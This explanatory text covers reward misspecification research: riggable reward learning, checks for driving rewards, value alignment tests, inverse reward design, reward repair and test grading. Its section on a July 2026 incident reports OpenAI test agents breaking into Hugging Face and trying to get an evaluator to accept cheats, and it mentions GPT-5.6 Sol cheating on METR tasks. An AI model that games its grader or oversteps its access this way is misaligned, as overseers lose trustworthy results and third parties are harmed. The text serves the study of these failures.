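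Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that restrict such steering. A learning process gives the probability of each reward function after each complete history. It is unriggable if, from every point in the history onwards, every policy gives the same expected reward function, which is the average of the candidates weighted by their probabilities. The process in the example is riggable because asking the mother gives the banker reward and asking the father gives the doctor reward.

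The stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, which means that facts about the environment determine the right reward and the agent only discovers them. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) for each environment μ such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ.

Whether the child's learning process meets these conditions depends on what the child expects the parents to answer.

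| What the child expects | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with either answer equally likely | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Yes | No |
| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | No | No |

In the second row, both rewards are equally likely whichever parent the child asks. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the reward depends on which parent the child asks, so facts about the parents alone don't determine it.

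Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the agent's policy can't change the facts. The main theorem gives a partial converse: if one may enlarge the set of possible environments, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history. The two processes therefore have the same optimal policies. In the second row, for example, the uninfluenceable process can assign a reward of 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor if both parents would say "banker", 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker if both would say "doctor", and the average of the banker and doctor rewards if they would disagree. When the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, and the average of the rewards assigned in those two cases is the banker reward.

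An unriggable process can still produce perverse behaviour. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent does better by swapping because losing on purpose is easier than winning. By the theorem, some uninfluenceable process has the same optimal policy. Even an uninfluenceable process therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the facts that determine the reward also have to be the right ones.

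A riggable process can also give an agent an incentive not to ask which reward applies. In a simulated grid, Armstrong and colleagues let a learning agent choose between money and a stethoscope. Both parents would say "doctor" if asked, but until the agent asked, its reward was an even mixture of the two careers' rewards. The agent learned to go straight for the money without asking, which earned 4.9 under the mixture after a small penalty for moving. Under the doctor reward, this earned −0.1, whereas going directly to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

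They propose basing the reward on what the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. They compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward that people would have written in an envelope if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but that doesn't change what the people would have written. The method makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but the result depends on which default policy the designer chooses. In the experiments, the default policy was to ask the mother, so her answer was correct by definition.

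The remedy also conflicts with the common safety precaution of letting people modify the learning process while the agent is running. Armstrong and colleagues note that such a process will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers have to decide many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI first said that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. METR's investigators judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to understand how their evaluation was scored. According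 to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), some of the problems were impossible, and the agents tried to get an automated evaluator to accept cheats as answers.

The incident shows that capable agents can put great effort into the scoring process instead of the task. Neither it nor GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's coding tasks shows that the training reward caused the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR had called for investigations, with access to the models and training data, into how such motives arise from training. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to one week of the agents' activity and a few days in its offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

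The judgement about motives is also uncertain. The investigators relied on an AI model to search the records, and METR's chief scientist told The Indian Express that the agents' reasoning often swayed the model's analysis.

Finding out how an evaluator works is different from altering it. If the evaluator would already accept a cheat, an agent has no need to change the evaluator. Judging plans by the current reward function would not remove the incentive to cheat, because that function already gives the cheat a high score.

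## Checking and repairing a reward when the true one is unknown

Most of the formal conditions require knowing the true reward, the permitted policies or the list of failures, but designers seldom have a full statement of any of these. They can usually say which of two outcomes is better, though, and such judgements are enough to expose some errors in a reward function, such as a high score for cheating, and correct others.

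### Eight checks by hand

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks that require only the written reward and some common sense. They applied them to 19 papers on training simulated cars and studied ten of these papers in detail, usually with help from the papers' authors. A reward that fails any of the first four checks is flawed, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

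| Problem to look for | Result or example |
|---|---|
| Bonuses for a style of driving, with no guarantee that they are safe | 13 of the 19 papers add such bonuses, and none of the eight studied in detail gives a guarantee |
| A ranking that contradicts a clear human judgement | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Too much tolerance for risk | 9 of 9 rewards |
| A loophole that trained agents exploit | A racing car that always keeps to the middle of the track |
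| A missing outcome | Passenger comfort |
| An outcome counted twice | Separate penalties for collisions and for repair costs |
| Tuning the reward by trial and error | All 8 papers whose authors described their design process |
| An incomplete description of the task | 9 of the 10 papers studied in detail |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards for tasks where collisions are possible give the crash a higher total. Collisions are impossible in the tenth task. One of the seven gives up to 5 points for each tenth of a second of driving and deducts 10 for a collision and 1 for leaving the lane, so about a fifth of a second of driving can offset a crash. On a 125-metre trip, crashing halfway scores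 601.5 and staying parked scores −50.

All nine rewards give the highest total to a successful trip, so an agent that can always drive safely has no incentive to crash. These rewards may meet the condition that every optimal policy is permitted. The wrong ranking matters when the agent can't drive safely, because the reward still favours driving over staying parked.

### How many metres is a collision worth?

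The third check measures how much risk a reward tolerates. It finds the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

total for staying parked = p × total for success + (1 − p) × total for a crash.

One 2018 reward function for crossing a road junction gives −0.01 for each 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing is about 20 metres long and takes 4 seconds, and that a parked car waits until the 20-second time limit.

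| Trip | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Successful crossing | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Staying parked | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |
| Crash halfway | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |

A successful crossing scores 1.8 points more than staying parked, and a crash scores 9.1 points less, so about five successes make up for one crash. Including the half-crossing before the crash, a car that averages more than about 110 metres between collisions therefore scores higher than a parked one. If a parked car scored 0 instead of −1, the threshold would still be only about 260 metres.

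Even the strictest of the nine rewards tolerates a collision about every kilometre. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 travel about 2,000 times as far per collision. For the junction reward to require even that standard, its collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10. These figures depend on assumed speeds and distances, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. But no plausible change in the assumptions would close a gap this large.

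Such a large penalty might teach an inexperienced agent never to move, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. They treat the acceptable level of risk as part of the task, separate from whatever penalty helps the agent learn at a particular stage.

They also suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that designers don't have to invent exchange rates between outcomes. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which puts the cost of a one-in-a-million risk of death at $11.60. Other outcomes are harder to price, even progress towards the destination. A reward proportional to distance values a taxi that always stops halfway the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest.

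*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards. It describes checking by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour as impractical for a task as complex as driving, and suggests that programs that generate critical traffic scenarios could be a first step towards automating the check. Comparing three imagined trips can reveal that a collision penalty is thousands of times too small, but it can't show that the reward values other trips correctly.

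### Which questions are enough?

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for a short test of whether an agent's reward agrees with a person's. They begin with an idealised tester who knows their own reward, R, exactly. An agent with reward R′ is aligned if every policy optimal under R′ is also optimal under R. This is the weakest of the formal conditions, where the permitted policies are those optimal under R.

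The test assumes that both rewards are weighted sums of the same features, such as whether a cell contains water. The tester constructs it as follows:

1. Find an optimal policy under R.
2. In each state, calculate the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes a given action once and then follows that policy.
3. For every pair of an optimal action and a worse one, subtract the worse action's totals from the optimal action's.
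4. Remove any comparison that the others already imply.

The agent passes if its own weights give every remaining difference a positive value. No single departure from the tester's optimal actions then raises the return under R′. The tester's optimal policy is therefore also optimal under R′, and every action the tester considers worse is worse for the agent. This follows from the step-by-step improvement argument behind Abel and colleagues' linear programme.

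For example, suppose an agent can reach its goal through six ordinary cells, or through two ordinary cells and one water cell. The dry route has four more ordinary cells and one fewer water cell. If the tester's weights are −1 for an ordinary cell and −50 for water, then without discounting the dry route is better by −4 + 50 = 46. An agent with weights of −1 and −5 passes the test because it also ranks the dry route higher, by 1 point, although its weight for water is only a tenth of the tester's. An agent with weights of −1 and −3 fails because it ranks the wet route higher by 1 point.

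In one of Brown and colleagues' grids, two comparisons are enough to verify any agent that meets the assumptions. One checks that the agent would rather reach the goal than wander over ordinary cells, and the other that it would rather cross ordinary cells than water.

Any agent that passes the test is aligned, but some aligned agents fail it. If the tester considers two actions tied for best, an agent might like one of them best and the other least. It would never take an action that the tester considers worse, but it would fail the comparison involving the action it likes least.

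The number of questions depends on what the tester can ask. In the table, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states that any action can lead to.

| What the agent reveals | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| The weights of its reward | 1 |
| Its reward in chosen states | At most k |
| Its values for states and actions | At most k(d + 1) |
| Its preferences between trajectories | For random trajectories, a number that grows logarithmically with the required accuracy |

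These results also require a rational agent, meaning one that takes only actions that are optimal under its reward. Without that assumption, observing the agent's actions can never prove that it makes no mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake in some state 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 observations of that state will include no mistake, and no finite number of observations reduces that chance to zero.

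### Two environments for a whole reward

A tester who can build environments can verify a rational agent using two environments. The tester rescales R so that the worst state has a reward of 0 and the best a reward of 1. In every other state, the agent can either stay forever or accept a gamble that sends it permanently to the best state with some probability and otherwise to the worst.

Suppose a state has a rescaled reward of 0.7. In the first test environment, gambling gives a 65% chance of reaching the best state, so the agent should stay. In the second, the chance is 75%, so the agent should gamble. If it chooses correctly in both, its own rescaled reward for that state must be between 0.65 and 0.75. Brown and colleagues prove that if the agent passes both tests in every state, with a margin of ε(1 − γ)/2 on either side, it loses at most ε in any environment with the same states and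 rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the margin of 0.05 limits the loss to 1 out of a maximum of 10.

The result is also claimed to hold across different discount factors, but then the margin is safe only if the tester calculates it for the largest discount factor. The proof must also exclude an agent that is indifferent between all states, since such an agent could pass the test by luck. The test uses only two environments, but the tester has to see the agent's choice in every state of both.

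Checking a written reward is easier in one respect, because the designer can read its weights, but the designer doesn't know the true reward. Brown and colleagues therefore also built approximate tests from people's preferences. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, one test reached 100% accuracy with six questions, chosen from 100 that the person had answered. In a small pilot with real human answers, accuracy was 72%.

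### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat the proxy reward as evidence of what the designer wants. Designers usually write a reward that works in the situations they have in mind, so the proxy is good evidence about those situations but may provide little evidence about others.

They assume that designers are more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. Let V(w) be the value, under a possible true reward w, of the behaviour that the proxy produces there. The probability of writing this proxy is then proportional to e^(βV(w)), where β measures how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule gives

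P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × e^(βV(w)) / Z(w).

P(w) is the probability of w before the agent sees the proxy. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the proxies the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w) prevents a reward from looking likely merely because it gives every behaviour a high value.

Computing Z(w) exactly would require finding the best behaviour for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. They either use a sample of proxies or treat the behaviour that the designer's proxy produces in training as if an expert had demonstrated it β times.

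Their main example is a robot that has to reach a target. The designer expects dirt and grass, and writes a reward that favours short routes that avoid grass. After deployment, the robot encounters lava, which the designer never considered. Suppose the true reward for a lava cell could be 0, −100 or 100, with equal probability. V(w) and Z(w) are the same in all three cases because the training environment contained no lava, so the robot is as uncertain about lava after seeing the proxy as it was before.

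Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. The table gives made-up totals for a short route through one lava cell and a longer route around it.

| Route | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth −100 | Lava worth 100 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | 8 | −92 | 108 | 8 | −92 |
| Around the lava | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A robot that maximises the average over a sample of possible rewards goes through the lava, just as it would if it treated the proxy as the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot maximise the worst case over the sample, which makes it go around the lava.

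This kind of planning needs a common reference point for the possible rewards. Adding 200 to both totals in the "−100" column wouldn't change which route is better under that reward. But the worst cases would become 8 for the route through the lava and 6 for the route around it, so the robot would cross the lava. In a preliminary comparison, the best reference point was the average behaviour from training, which was given a value of zero under every reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right reference point to depend on the situation.

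The same method helps when two signals agree in training but not afterwards. In another version, two sensors identify terrain correctly during training, but later one classifies lava as the target and the other classifies it as grass. Rewards based on either sensor fit the training behaviour equally well, so the cautious robot heads for a target that both sensors identify.

The robot reliably avoided these errors in simple grids where it had a separate feature for each kind of terrain. In a harder test, it received only raw measurements, and the designer had forgotten that lava existed. It still avoided lava when the reward depended directly on the measurements, but it did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. The inference was harder with the classifier because the training behaviour the robot reasoned from then depended on the classifier's labels, which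 are not a weighted sum of the measurements.

The cautious robot also avoids good things that it has never seen, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask the designer about them. The inference can also fail if none of the rewards the robot considers is close to the true one. And it depends on the proxy working in training, but many of the rewards in Booth and colleagues' food-and-water task failed in some layouts. A robot that trained in one of those layouts would treat a mistake in the reward as evidence of what its designer wanted.

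### Repairing a reward with comparisons

A designer can also correct the proxy after seeing what it leads to. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* automates this with a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It keeps the original proxy and adds a learned correction, g:

repaired reward(s, a, s′) = proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

The method starts with a correction of zero and repeats four steps:

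1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Pair examples of its behaviour with examples from a reference policy.
3. Ask a person which example in each pair is better.
4. Fit the correction to all the answers so far.

Many corrections can fit the same answers. Suppose the delivery robot's proxy gave 11 for the school yard instead of 9.8. The trained robot would cross the school yard, but the person would prefer the back road, which has a proxy value of 6. The correction could raise the back road's value above 11 or lower the school yard's below 6.

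The method favours lowering rewards because designers' mistakes often consist of rewarding something too much. It does this with two penalties on the size of the correction. One applies to both examples when the original proxy ranked them correctly, and the other applies only to the better example when the proxy ranked them wrongly. Both penalties fade over time, so the method can still raise rewards that are too low.

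### How much the repair guarantees

The main theorem about reward hacking is that once the optimal policy stops changing from one round to the next, its true value is at least that of the reference policy. This requires the person to judge each example by its regret, which here means how much its actions lost compared with the best available ones, regardless of luck. The person's answers must also be error-free and cover every possible pair of examples, and the repaired reward must agree with every answer.

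Under these assumptions, every action of the agent's policy is optimal under the repaired reward, so its examples have no regret under that reward. No reference example can then rank above them. The repaired reward matches the person's preferences, so the person never preferred a reference example to one of the agent's. The agent's policy therefore has no more true regret than the reference policy.

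The researchers acknowledge that people may not judge whole examples by regret. The simulated people in their experiments gave noisy answers that depended on total reward, so the experiments don't fully meet the theorem's assumptions. A separate theorem covers a version of the method that explores more deliberately, in tasks where the true total reward is a weighted sum of known features. This version's total regret over T rounds grows roughly with the square root of T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The researchers did not test this version.

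They also describe the repaired and true rewards as unhackable, but only with respect to two policies, the final one and the reference. The delivery robot's original proxy shows how this falls short of full unhackability. The main road has the highest proxy value, so the robot takes it in the first round. The person and the proxy both rank it above the back road, so the repair ends without changing the proxy. The final policy is excellent, but the reward still ranks the school yard and the back road in the wrong order because nobody compared them.

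The experiments used Pan and colleagues' traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations, along with a grid in which an agent waters tomatoes. In the grid, visiting a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered, so an agent trained on the proxy never waters them all. Policies trained on the repaired rewards beat the reference policy in all four settings. Their final results matched or exceeded those of every other method compared, including learning a reward from scratch, limiting how far the agent departs from the reference policy, and fitting a correction in the usual way. Each result averages only three runs.

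The method also did well when the reference policy was random, although a guarantee of doing no worse than random is very weak. Training for longer on the repaired reward did not hurt performance in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but performance eventually fell in the insulin task. The comparisons covered only the policies that arose during repair, so further training could lead to behaviour that nobody had judged.

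### Tests that grade language models

Developers often score a language model's code with automatic tests, and Knox and colleagues' three trips have close equivalents in this setting. A correct program corresponds to the successful trip, an honest report of failure to the parked car, and a program that games the tests to the crash. If the grader gives 1 for passing and 0 otherwise, a program that games the tests undetected scores as much as a correct program and more than an honest report of failure.

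The exchange-rate calculation also applies here. Suppose a reviewer catches one cheat in ten and deducts c points instead of awarding 1 point. Cheating then earns 0.9 − 0.1c on average, so an honest failure, which earns 0, is the better choice only if c is above 9.

A faulty test can also reject correct programs. If it rejects all of them, an agent can score only by cheating. In the Hugging Face incident, some of the agents' problems were reportedly impossible. SWE-bench Pro is a set of programming tasks for testing AI models, and OpenAI estimated in a July 2026 audit that about 30% of its public tasks are broken. Those tasks are not training rewards, but training can use the same kind of scorer.

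Developers usually respond to cheating by fixing the training environments that allowed it. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that this probably leaves the hacks that are harder to catch. Suppose a set of environments has 50 obvious flaws and 50 subtle ones, and each audit finds 90% of the remaining obvious flaws but only 10% of the subtle ones. After three audits, almost no obvious flaws remain, but about 36 subtle ones do. Any cheating a model then learns in these environments will be the kind that the audits tend to miss.

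AISI considers it an open question whether this process leads to increasingly complex hacks. It also cites 2025 work in which some ways of supervising how a model reaches its answers made reward hacking harder to spot.

One of its proposals is a contest in which one team builds flawed reward models and another tries to find the flaws. Researchers have already run a similar exercise with deliberately misaligned models. Because the first team knows which flaws it planted, the contest would measure how many an audit misses. If auditors found 8 of 20 planted flaws, their finding none in a real reward model would be weak evidence that it was sound. The estimated miss rate would apply only to flaws that resemble the planted ones.
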